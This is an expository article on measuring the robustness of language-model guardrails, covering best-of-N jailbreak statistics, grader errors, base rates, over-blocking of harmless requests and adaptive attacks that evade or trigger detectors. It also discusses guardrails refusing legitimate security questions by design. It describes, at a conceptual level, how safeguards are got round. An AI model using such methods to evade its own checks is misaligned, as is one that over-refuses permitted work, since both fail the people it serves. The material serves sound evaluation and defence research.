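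Some attackers need a jailbreak to work repeatedly, for example to build a service on it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore uses a stricter count, in which a request is broken only if all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all k succeed is pᵏ. An attack that works half the time succeeds at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, but succeeds in all five only 3% of the time. The looser count, which requires only one success, suits an attacker who wants one set of instructions.

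### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula rarely fits a real attack exactly. Resending a prompt that an input classifier has blocked normally achieves nothing. A human attacker learns from each refusal, which raises p over time, and an account ban may end the attack. Harmful requests also differ in difficulty, which matters more than one might expect.

Attacks on two sets of 100 harmful requests can have the same average success probability per attempt but succeed on very different numbers of requests when repeated. If every request has a success probability of 0.1%, 1,000 attempts at each will succeed at least once on about 63 of them. The average is also 0.1% if ten requests have a probability of 1% and the other ninety have a probability of zero, but the same number of attempts will then succeed only on those ten.

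Applying the formula to each request separately avoids this error but creates another. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, its estimated probability of success is zero, and the formula then predicts that every further attempt will fail too.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model how the probabilities vary between requests. They assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, and fit its two parameters to the number of successes per request. If R(n) is the share of requests broken after n attempts each, their preferred estimate for a larger number N is

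R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) · (n/N)^α

where α is the parameter that controls how many requests have probabilities close to zero. With 60% of requests broken after 100 attempts and α = 0.4, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000. A larger α means that the remaining requests fall faster.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests with three automated attacks, two models and two graders. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The simple formula, applied to each request, was off by 12.04 points and always underestimated. The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was ahead on the first attempt but behind by the fifteenth.

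A tenfold extrapolation is fairly modest, and extrapolating much further may not work. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which covers only mid-size open models, reports that success did not follow a fixed power law and that the hardest prompts in a finite set shape the curve.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate over many different requests instead of many attempts at the same one. If request i gets a harmful answer with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n requests is

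1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, which a small test may miss. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities in the test, convert each to −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating these values to the logarithm of the number of requests. They then extend the line to estimate the highest probability among a much larger number of requests.

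When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% would count as good if the true risk were 0.1% or 10%. Their forecasts for the worst request were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach and used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, with good results. Both methods assume that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues restrict theirs to attackers who don't adapt.

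### What small counts can show

A test with no breaks still leaves room for a substantial success rate. If n independent trials all fail, the highest rate that would produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

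Counts slightly above zero are nearly as uncertain. The intervals below treat breaks as rare, independent events.

| Breaks found | 95% interval for the long-run average in tests of the same size |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 13 | 6.9 to 22.2 |

These are the counts for the four guardrails that Cunningham and colleagues compare. The oldest had the 13 breaks, and the other counts are too small to rank the three newer systems.

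Attempts that resemble one another carry less information than their number suggests. If 30 testers make ten attempts each, and the correlation between one tester's attempts is 0.2, a standard correction divides the 300 attempts by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

This leaves the equivalent of about 107 independent trials, and the upper limit after a clean run rises from 1% to nearly 3%.

### Errors by the grader

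All of these counts depend on a grader, the person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models and graded the answers in three ways. The crudest grader, which counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave a family of translation-based attacks a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that judged how specific and convincing the answers were gave the same family 2.7%. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers had only translated the request back into English.

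A tester can correct for a grader's errors by having people label a sample of the attempts. The sample gives the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of real successes that it counts, and its specificity, which is the share of real failures that it rejects. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the rate that such a grader would report:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

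Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that act as graders. With an observed rate of 4%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, it gives

(0.04 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.87 ≈ 1.1%

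In 1,000 attempts, the grader would count 40 successes, and about 30 of them would be false.

A small error in the specificity changes the corrected figure a lot, however. If the specificity is 96% instead of 97%, the estimate drops to zero, and if it is 98%, the estimate doubles to 2.3%. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 hand-labelled failures, which is more than the total number of attempts in many tests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens with weak graders.

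An observed rate of zero is worse still, because the formula then gives a negative rate (−3.4% with the figures above). *Catching One in Five* (2026), which is about graders for AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that nobody can bound the true rate from a grader's 0% without independent human labels. That is slightly too strong if testers already know the grader's sensitivity to every kind of break. They seldom do, and a grader that completely misses one kind will report 0% for that kind however common it is. A person should therefore read some of the attempts that the grader marked as failures.

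Repeated attempts increase the number of false successes. If a grader with 97% specificity grades 100 harmless answers to the same request, and its errors are independent, it has a 95% chance of counting at least one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 for 100 answers to each of 50 unaltered harmful requests. The crude grader counted at least one success for every request, and the language-model grader did so for half of them.

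A comparison can be unfair even if the same grader scores every system. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers break 50% of the time, with a grader that judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. The reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader misses more successful attacks on the first system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second. Correcting the rates requires separate labels for each system, and ideally for each attack.

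### When almost everything is harmless

Most of the grader's 40 successes were false because real successes were rare. Detectors in production have the same problem on a much larger scale. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are correct is

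πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the base rate, d the share of intrusive records that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate.

Even if the detector catches every intrusive record, a false positive rate of 0.001% means that only about 66% of alarms are correct. At a rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are correct. If the detector catches 70% of intrusive records instead of all of them, the 66% falls only to 58%, so false alarms affect the share of correct alarms far more than misses do. Axelsson doubted that a security officer would keep taking alarms seriously if half of them were false. He relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, and had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this.

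A guardrail on a popular chatbot might see 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. If it catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 0.05% of the rest, it raises 95 correct flags and

9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

false ones. The share of correct flags is 95 / 5,095, or about 1.9%. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise it only to 2.0%. To get half the flags right, the owner would need a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 100,000.

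Whether 1.9% is acceptable depends on what a flag does. If each flag causes one refusal, then 5,000 harmless exchanges in 10 million are refused, an annoyance most providers could probably accept. If each flag closes an account, the provider bans more than 50 innocent customers for every guilty one.

A slower second check on the flagged exchanges helps a lot. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, about 63% of the remaining flags are correct. That figure is probably optimistic, because the harmless exchanges that the first detector wrongly flagged are probably hard for the second to classify as well.

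Test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases don't show this problem. On such a set, more than 99.9% of the same guardrail's flags would be correct. The miss rate and the false positive rate can carry over from a test to production if the cases are similar, but the share of correct flags can carry over only if the base rate of harmful cases is similar too.

### Testing for over-blocking

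The 0.05% in this example is an average over all harmless traffic, and some users may be blocked much more often. If questions about computer security make up 1% of harmless traffic, and the guardrail blocks 4% of them but only 0.01% of everything else, the overall rate is still 0.05%. But someone who works in security would have one in 25 of their security questions refused.

An over-blocking test sends harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and measures the share that the system refuses. It helps determine whether people who work close to a forbidden subject can use the system at all. Cunningham and colleagues encountered over-blocking when they set a probe and two separate classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe flagged more of the harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

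It can be difficult to establish that a request in such a test is harmless. Scale Labs, the research arm of the AI company Scale, took 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Defenders scan their own networks for weaknesses and take apart attackers' tools, so their requests often look just like an attacker's. Because the competition's organisers have authorised this work, it is fairly clear that a refusal is an error, which is harder to establish for prompts that a researcher has invented.

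A provider may refuse some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic says the cybersecurity classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 have a "safety margin" in which they block requests that the company would prefer to allow. It made this margin larger than for earlier models so that fewer dangerous requests would get through. An over-blocking test can measure how much this hinders legitimate users, but whether the larger margin is justified also depends on the dangerous requests it stops that would otherwise get through.

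### Scoring the request and the answer separately

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a way to test for harmful answers and excessive refusals together. The method is sensible, although the article is partly an advertisement. It appeared in November 2026 on the website of Scale, which sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and public bodies.

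Graders first score how harmful the request is, before reading the answer, because the answer could make the request look more or less malicious than it is. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. A user given an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while a user given working code only has to find a target.

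The two scores together set the severity, from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation because an attacker may collect a tool in pieces that each look harmless.

Scale's testers look for excessive refusals by writing four versions of a prompt on the same topic and checking that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. This design is better than using two unrelated lists of harmful and harmless prompts, because a detector that reacts only to the topic could separate the lists quite well but would treat all four versions alike.

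Separate scores also help locate a fault. If a plainly malicious request reached the model, the input guardrail missed it. If an innocent request led to a dangerous answer, the input guardrail had little to detect, and the output guardrail should have caught the answer.

In September 2026 Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse against six models. A language model graded the answers, counting one as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The highest violation rate was 44%, for an open-weight model. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. The gap between 44% and 1% is too large to be noise, but the lowest figures are hard to interpret without the grader's error rates. Under 1% of 1,849 is at most 18 prompts, and a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of non-violating answers would count about that many by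 mistake.

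## Why do fixed test sets overstate a detector's strength?

Scale ran the same 1,849 prompts against six models, which allows a fair comparison between them. The results are a poorer guide to how any of the models would fare against an attacker who reads a refusal and tries something else. Unlike an adaptive attack, a static test set like Scale's does not change in response to the detector.

The two kinds of test can give completely different results. A guardrail that blocks only exact copies of 500 publicly listed jailbreaks would miss none of them and raise almost no false alarms, but it would stop almost no other attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) generalises this in an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", which states that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that prevents it.

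Developers build milder versions of this guardrail without intending to cheat. They train on published jailbreaks because those are the examples they have, and they tend to ship whichever version scores best on a public benchmark. Suppose a team trains 20 versions that would each miss 10% of harmful prompts in the long run, tests each on 200 prompts, and picks the one that misses the fewest. If the errors are independent, luck alone lowers the winner's measured miss rate to about 6%.

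An adaptive attacker chooses prompts after the developer has finished, so this kind of luck doesn't help the detector. Adaptive tests can still overstate a detector's strength, though usually by less than fixed ones. A successful attack proves that the detector has a hole, but a failed one may only mean that the tester did a poor job. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack works and nobody can try them all.

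### Re-testing published defences

Most of the evidence for this comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would see nothing odd. By 2017 researchers had largely failed to build classifiers that label such images correctly, and many had turned instead to detectors that reject them.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten of these detectors from seven papers. They began with an attacker who used a strong existing attack and did not know there was a detector. Even then, six of the ten were significantly less effective than people had believed. An attacker with full knowledge could evade all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

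On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of the ten detectors caught 98.5% of the images from an attacker who didn't know about it. Static tests produce figures like this. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at the detector as well as the classifier, it succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more alteration.

An adaptive test can also mislead if the attack is weak. One detector looked for images on which a partly randomised classifier gave inconsistent answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it caught 95% of the images made by an attacker unaware of it. It still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner first adapted their attack, and had they stopped there, they would have reported a moderately good defence. They worked out why the attempt had failed, and the next version succeeded 98% of the time. They still considered this the only one of the ten detectors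 they had not completely broken, because evading it required much larger changes to the images.

The next year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues drew on this experience to write a checklist for evaluating defences. They warn against following it mechanically, since a worthless defence could probably pass every item. They also advise against citing the 2017 paper to justify testing only against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, since withstanding such an attacker is the minimum a detector should achieve.

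According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they took thirteen recent defences from three top conferences, they circumvented all of them. Many of the designers had reused an attack that once beat some other defence, without adapting it to their own.

Several of the thirteen defenses were detectors. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected their attack on one of them to fail, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. At a false positive rate of 5%, its robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the system still handled correctly, fell from 30% to 11%. A variant of it fell from 55% to 37%. Another detector flagged none of the attacks, and the classifier it protected dropped to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

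Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate for all defences. A defence that falls from 55% to 37% also still offers some protection. The pattern has nevertheless carried over to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

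Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They gave the example of AutoAttack, which combines four standard attacks with fixed settings and only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely. They reached this conclusion before AI agents could write and debug attack code, so it may no longer hold. AutoAttack remains popular. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a response to the 2019 checklist and runs it on 1,024 images. AutoAttack computes new changes to the inputs for each model, so it isn't a static test set, but its design stays the same whatever the defence. Tramèr and colleagues also note that it can't be applied directly to many detectors.

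### A fall from 91.0% to 33.8%

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models on both public and new prompts. The models came from Meta, Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba, Allen AI and one community project, and each was run once on each of 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were written for the study, and most of them put the request in a professional setting such as research or a corporate security review.

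Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best, with 85.3% of its verdicts correct (95% confidence interval 83.4% to 87.1%). It scored 91.0% on the public prompts but 33.8% on the new ones. Young gives separate scores on public and new prompts for nine models, and all nine did worse on the new ones, though IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points.

Young suspects training-data contamination, meaning that the guardrails were trained on the public prompts or close copies of them. He concedes that he can't prove it, and at least two other explanations are worth considering.

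The simplest is the mix of prompts. Accuracy counts harmless prompts that a guardrail passes as well as harmful ones that it blocks. By Young's category totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones. (His table of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445, but the category totals agree with the accuracies he reports.) A guardrail that simply passed everything would score

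500 / 1,300 ≈ 38.5% on the public prompts and 10 / 145 ≈ 6.9% on the new ones

It would appear to lose 32 points on unfamiliar attacks without having learned anything in the first place.

The last two columns below cover only harmful prompts, which removes this effect. They are calculated from Young's percentages, and they are ranges because he doesn't report how each model did on the ten harmless new prompts.

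| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

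LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the change in the mix of harmful and benign prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public and new sets. The three strongest models did perform worse on the new prompts, and their drops are far too large to be due to chance, given Young's margin of error of 8.2 points on those prompts.

The new prompts may also have been harder, or less clearly harmful. Young describes the public prompts as tending to be direct requests for something harmful, and the new ones as hiding the intent in a plausible context. Novelty and difficulty changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Some of the new prompts hardly seem harmful. One category includes a question about which household chemicals one should never mix, and the guardrails let 88% of that category through, which counts as misses in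 the study. Another prompt is a plea for a late refund after a bereavement, which a shop might refuse but a guardrail for harmful content has little reason to block.

Young reports that the people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They evidently shared a standard, but Alibaba or Google may have trained their guardrails to a different one.

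Error rates on old jailbreaks count against contamination as a general explanation. Jailbreaks that people shared online in 2022 and 2023 are among the most likely to be in training data, yet the ten models together got 57% of them wrong. On the plainly worded requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, error rates ranged from 9% to 28%. Directness seems to matter at least as much as familiarity. Contamination could still explain Qwen3Guard's results, since it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts, including old jailbreaks. A better test would use new prompts that match the public ones in topic and directness. If Qwen3Guard also failed on those, memorised wording would be the likely cause.

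The 91.0% score was a poor predictor of performance on professionally framed requests, whatever the cause. Young recommends generalisation ability as the primary measure of a guardrail. Ranking guardrails by the gap between the two scores would be a mistake, though, because a guardrail that guesses at random has no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts and misclassified a third of the harmless ones.

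Young's claim that smaller guardrails may be better has a similar problem. The 1-billion-parameter LlamaGuard-3 scored 59.9% and the 8-billion one 48.4%, but the smaller model also wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the larger. The two models are at different points on the trade-off between misses and false alarms, and the one that flags more scores higher when most of the test prompts are harmful.

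ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the instructions Young put around each prompt, while Qwen3Guard's changed by only one point. Two models sometimes wrote a full answer to the user's request instead of a verdict. Nvidia's model did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young regards this as worse than a miss because the guardrail itself produces harmful text. In most deployments, though, software would read the guardrail's output and the user would never see it. The more common danger is probably that the software treats a missing verdict as permission.

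Young's new prompts are still a fixed test set. The study used the same prompts for every guardrail and tried each one once, so the 33.8% doesn't measure how Qwen3Guard would do against a person who kept revising their prompts.

### Checking the attacker

Readers of an adaptive test need to judge whether the attack was strong. Carlini and colleagues suggest checks that can reveal a weak attack without anyone having to invent a stronger one.

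The tester should first state the attacker's budget. For images, this is usually the largest change the attacker may make to the pixels. For a guardrail, it is more likely to be a number of queries, hours of work or accounts. Without a stated budget, "the attack failed" means little, because no later result could contradict it.

Success should not fall as the budget grows. An attacker with 1,000 queries can always stop after 100, so if S(k) is the success rate of the best attack with budget k, then

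S(k) ≤ S(k′) whenever k ≤ k′

If an attack's reported success rate is 30% at 100 queries and 20% at 1,000, either the samples are too small or the attack is faulty. If the success rate still rises when the effort doubles, the test stopped too early.

More access should never make an attacker weaker, because someone who holds the detector's weights can ignore them and attack from outside. When a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the white-box attack isn't working properly, and its failures don't show that the detector is strong. The same warning sign appears in a published evaluation where the tailored attack did worse than the generic one. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), which covers defences that adjust themselves to each input, mentions this evaluation.

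Tramèr and colleagues found a clue of this kind in the detector that later flagged none of their attacks. Its designers had reported that one standard attack succeeded 8.5% of the time and a close variant over 32%, although the two rates normally differ by a few points. Tramèr and colleagues therefore checked the code and found that the attack departed from the usual method.

Another useful check is to run the attack on a system with no detector, or on one that others have already broken. An attack that fails there is too weak to test a detector. For images, Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker who can change an image without limit should succeed 100% of the time, because they can replace it altogether. With guardrails, this last check works for the rate of getting past the detector but not for attack success rate. Someone who can change a request without limit can make it harmless,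 and it will then pass but no longer get them what they wanted.

When a test includes several attacks, the tester should combine them case by case. Suppose one attack breaks prompts 1 to 4 out of ten and another breaks prompts 4 to 7. Each has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can try both breaks seven prompts, or 70%. In symbols, with s(a, x) equal to 1 if attack a works on prompt x and 0 otherwise, the figure to report is

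meanₓ maxₐ s(a, x), which is at least as large as maxₐ meanₓ s(a, x)

A consistently weak attack can pass most of these checks. Kramár and colleagues found that repeated rewording did not significantly improve on a single rewrite, and their attack fails none of the checks. Rewording may have reached its limit, or the rewording model may have used its extra attempts poorly.

Other researchers can improve on a weak test if they have access to the detector. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors in 2017 but could not get the code for seven of them, even on request, so they had to rebuild those seven first. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defenses they examined.

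### Attacks that cause false alarms

An attacker may want the detector to flag harmless inputs. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker, perhaps a competitor of an AI service, who makes small changes to harmless pictures and posts them online. When a stranger downloads one and uploads it to the service with an ordinary request, the guardrail blocks the request. The attacker doesn't know in advance what the stranger will ask.

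Shi and colleagues tested four guardrail models that check pictures together with text. The attacker had full access to the weights and by default ran 2,000 rounds of computation on each picture. Under the larger of two limits on how much the attacker could change a picture, the guardrails wrongly flagged between 75.6% and 85.9% of the altered pictures when they came with realistic requests. The guardrails almost never flagged the originals, partly because the team had picked pictures that passed.

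They could also choose which category the guardrail assigned to a harmless picture, such as violent crime, and this worked in 77% to 81% of cases. This is worse than a refusal if the service suspends accounts over serious categories. Compressing or blurring the pictures first, as many services do, reduced the success rate against one guardrail from 78.4% to between 61% and 71%.

The pictures succeeded only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time against guardrails other than the one they targeted. Shi and colleagues present this as convenient for an attacker who runs a competing service, because that service stays unaffected. It is also the main limit on the threat, because the attacker has to know which guardrail a service uses and have its weights. An attacker may be able to learn the guardrail's identity and obtain its weights if the service runs an unmodified open-weight model.

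Altered pictures could matter even if they are rare. Suppose a guardrail normally refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. If one harmless request in 1,000 contains an altered picture, and 80% of those set off the guardrail, they add 0.08 percentage points, more than doubling the rate. A false positive rate measured on ordinary traffic would miss this, since nobody in the sample was trying to cause refusals. The owner might respond by raising the threshold, which would let more harmful material through. A threat model for a guardrail should therefore cover attackers who want to cause false alarms as well as those who want to evade it.

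### Do real attackers have this much access?

Shi and colleagues' attack relies on gradients, which show how a detector's score would change with each small change to the input. Computing them directly requires the detector's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues object that "real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they worked with people from industry and could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack.

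The objection is especially strong for detectors that monitor network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see such a detector's weights and aren't meant to query it. They also can't freely change one measurement of the traffic, because the measurements depend on one another. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the view that simple, blind changes are the most practical attack, and argues that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit.

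Much of this is right. The transfer rates below 4% in Shi and colleagues' own experiment show that an attack can become much less effective without access to its target, so a white-box success rate is not a forecast of break-ins. But the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack that evades a detector triggers no alarm for anyone to investigate.

Attackers can also beat a detector without having its weights. Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who knew the type of detector and how it was trained, but had neither the detector nor its training data. This attacker trained a copy on separate data and attacked that. Against the randomised detector, 90% of the attacks on digits that beat the copy also beat the original, and allowing 15% more alteration raised the figure to 98%. The Proofpoint case also involved a copy, trained using leaked scores instead of separate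 data. Anyone can download the weights of the ten guardrails that Young tested.

The objection is about gradients, but an adaptive attack doesn't need them. A person who rewords a request after each refusal is adapting to the guardrail using only a text box. Carlini and colleagues, who favour white-box tests, agree that a defence meant for security needs a threat model that resembles some real adversary. They expect a spam filter whose attackers can't access the model to need a very different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system.

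A tester can measure how often attacks succeed with and without access to the detector's weights. If outsiders with 1,000 queries succeed 5% of the time and attackers with the weights succeed 90%, the detector is adequate only while its weights stay secret. The owner then knows to guard the weights closely and have a replacement detector ready in case they leak.

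## How is a red team run against a language model's guardrail?

Whether a 5% success rate for outsiders is tolerable depends on who the outsiders are and what they want. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) recommends that developers settle this first. In its five steps, the developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards it plans to use, documents evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The paper behind it, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

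Anthropic has published a detailed account of how red teams attacked its Constitutional Classifiers guardrail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original, and Cunningham and colleagues describe its successors. AISI's steps are a convenient order for examining what Anthropic did, though Anthropic wasn't following them, because the original bounty ended before AISI published them.

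### What must the guardrail prevent?

AISI suggests turning a rule for users into a requirement for the safeguards. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". The developer should also specify which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

Sharma and colleagues are mainly worried about non-experts who want to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Such people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so they need a model that reliably gives detailed help with most of the steps. The guardrail therefore has to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as strategies that reliably extract highly detailed harmful information on the vast majority of queries in a domain.

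They illustrate the point with a simple model of a weapons project as a series of N steps. Based on their most successful tester, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and partial information otherwise. If partial information were useless and the steps were independent, the chance of getting through all of them would be

0.6ᴺ

which is 0.6% for ten steps. It rises to about 5% if the attacker already knows how to do four of the ten. Sharma and colleagues say that the model is only illustrative. Its result depends heavily on how much the attacker can learn without the language model.

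The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown a worrying gap. The bounty did pay for partial successes, and Sharma and colleagues report how many questions each attack got the model to answer. But Willison is right that a guardrail can still have many partial jailbreaks even if testers find no universal one.

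### Which safeguards does the test cover?

The safeguards plan in AISI's second step lists three kinds of safeguard. System safeguards stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep attackers off the system, and maintenance safeguards ensure the other two stay effective. The plan doesn't cover protection against model theft.

Constitutional Classifiers are system safeguards named after their "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model writes examples of allowed and blocked content, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples and on translated and reworded versions of them. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

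A red team that attacks only the classifiers does not test the measures used alongside them. When Anthropic ran a week-long public demo in February 2025, it left the classifiers unchanged so that participants could look for weaknesses in a fixed system. Anthropic says that on live traffic it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and update the classifiers when someone finds a weakness. Those measures would presumably make a real attack harder, but the demo doesn't show by how much.

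### Recruiting and paying the testers

Anthropic ran the original two-month bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, chosen for their available time, experience and ethical judgment. They ranged from university professors and professional red teamers to motivated newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

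Every tester had the same ten CBRN questions, worded to reveal nothing dangerous. Anthropic also described the system's architecture to the testers, so they knew more than a black-box attacker would. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got answered. For most of the programme, testers who submitted a report found out which of their answers had passed and could try once more. Sharma and colleagues point out that real attackers would get much less feedback.

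The time testers spent is hard to measure because nobody watched them work. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short periods, counted the periods in which each tester was active, and calibrated the totals against hours that testers reported in a survey. They estimate 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in their abstract reflects the low end of this range, although the whole range could be too high if testers exaggerated their hours.

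The programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour. Testers who found nothing received only $50 for each survey response, so they had good reason to give up early on a hard target. Someone who wants a weapon may be more persistent. Sharma and colleagues accept that people with stronger incentives might have found more powerful attacks.

According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, an invitation-only programme to test the classifiers guarding Claude Opus 4 began in May 2025. The campaigns that Cunningham and colleagues report used eight questions and paid at most $25,000 to $35,000 per jailbreak. Partway through, Anthropic replaced four of the questions and gave testers the old ones, with their marking schemes, for practice. It also began paying more for jailbreaks that drew detailed answers to every question, and less for narrow ones.

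### What counts as a break?

Grading starts with an unprotected model, which Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to refuse. This model answers each target question, and a language model turns its answers into a rubric, a checklist of the important points. Another language model then checks the tester's answer against the rubric, and the answer passes if it scores at least half the unprotected model's average.

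Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that passes on more than five of the eight questions. They report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning that no single attack passed on all eight. But in a footnote they define universal jailbreaks as strategies that consistently work on a majority of the target queries. An attack that passes on six of eight arguably meets that definition, so their claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak is weaker than it sounds.

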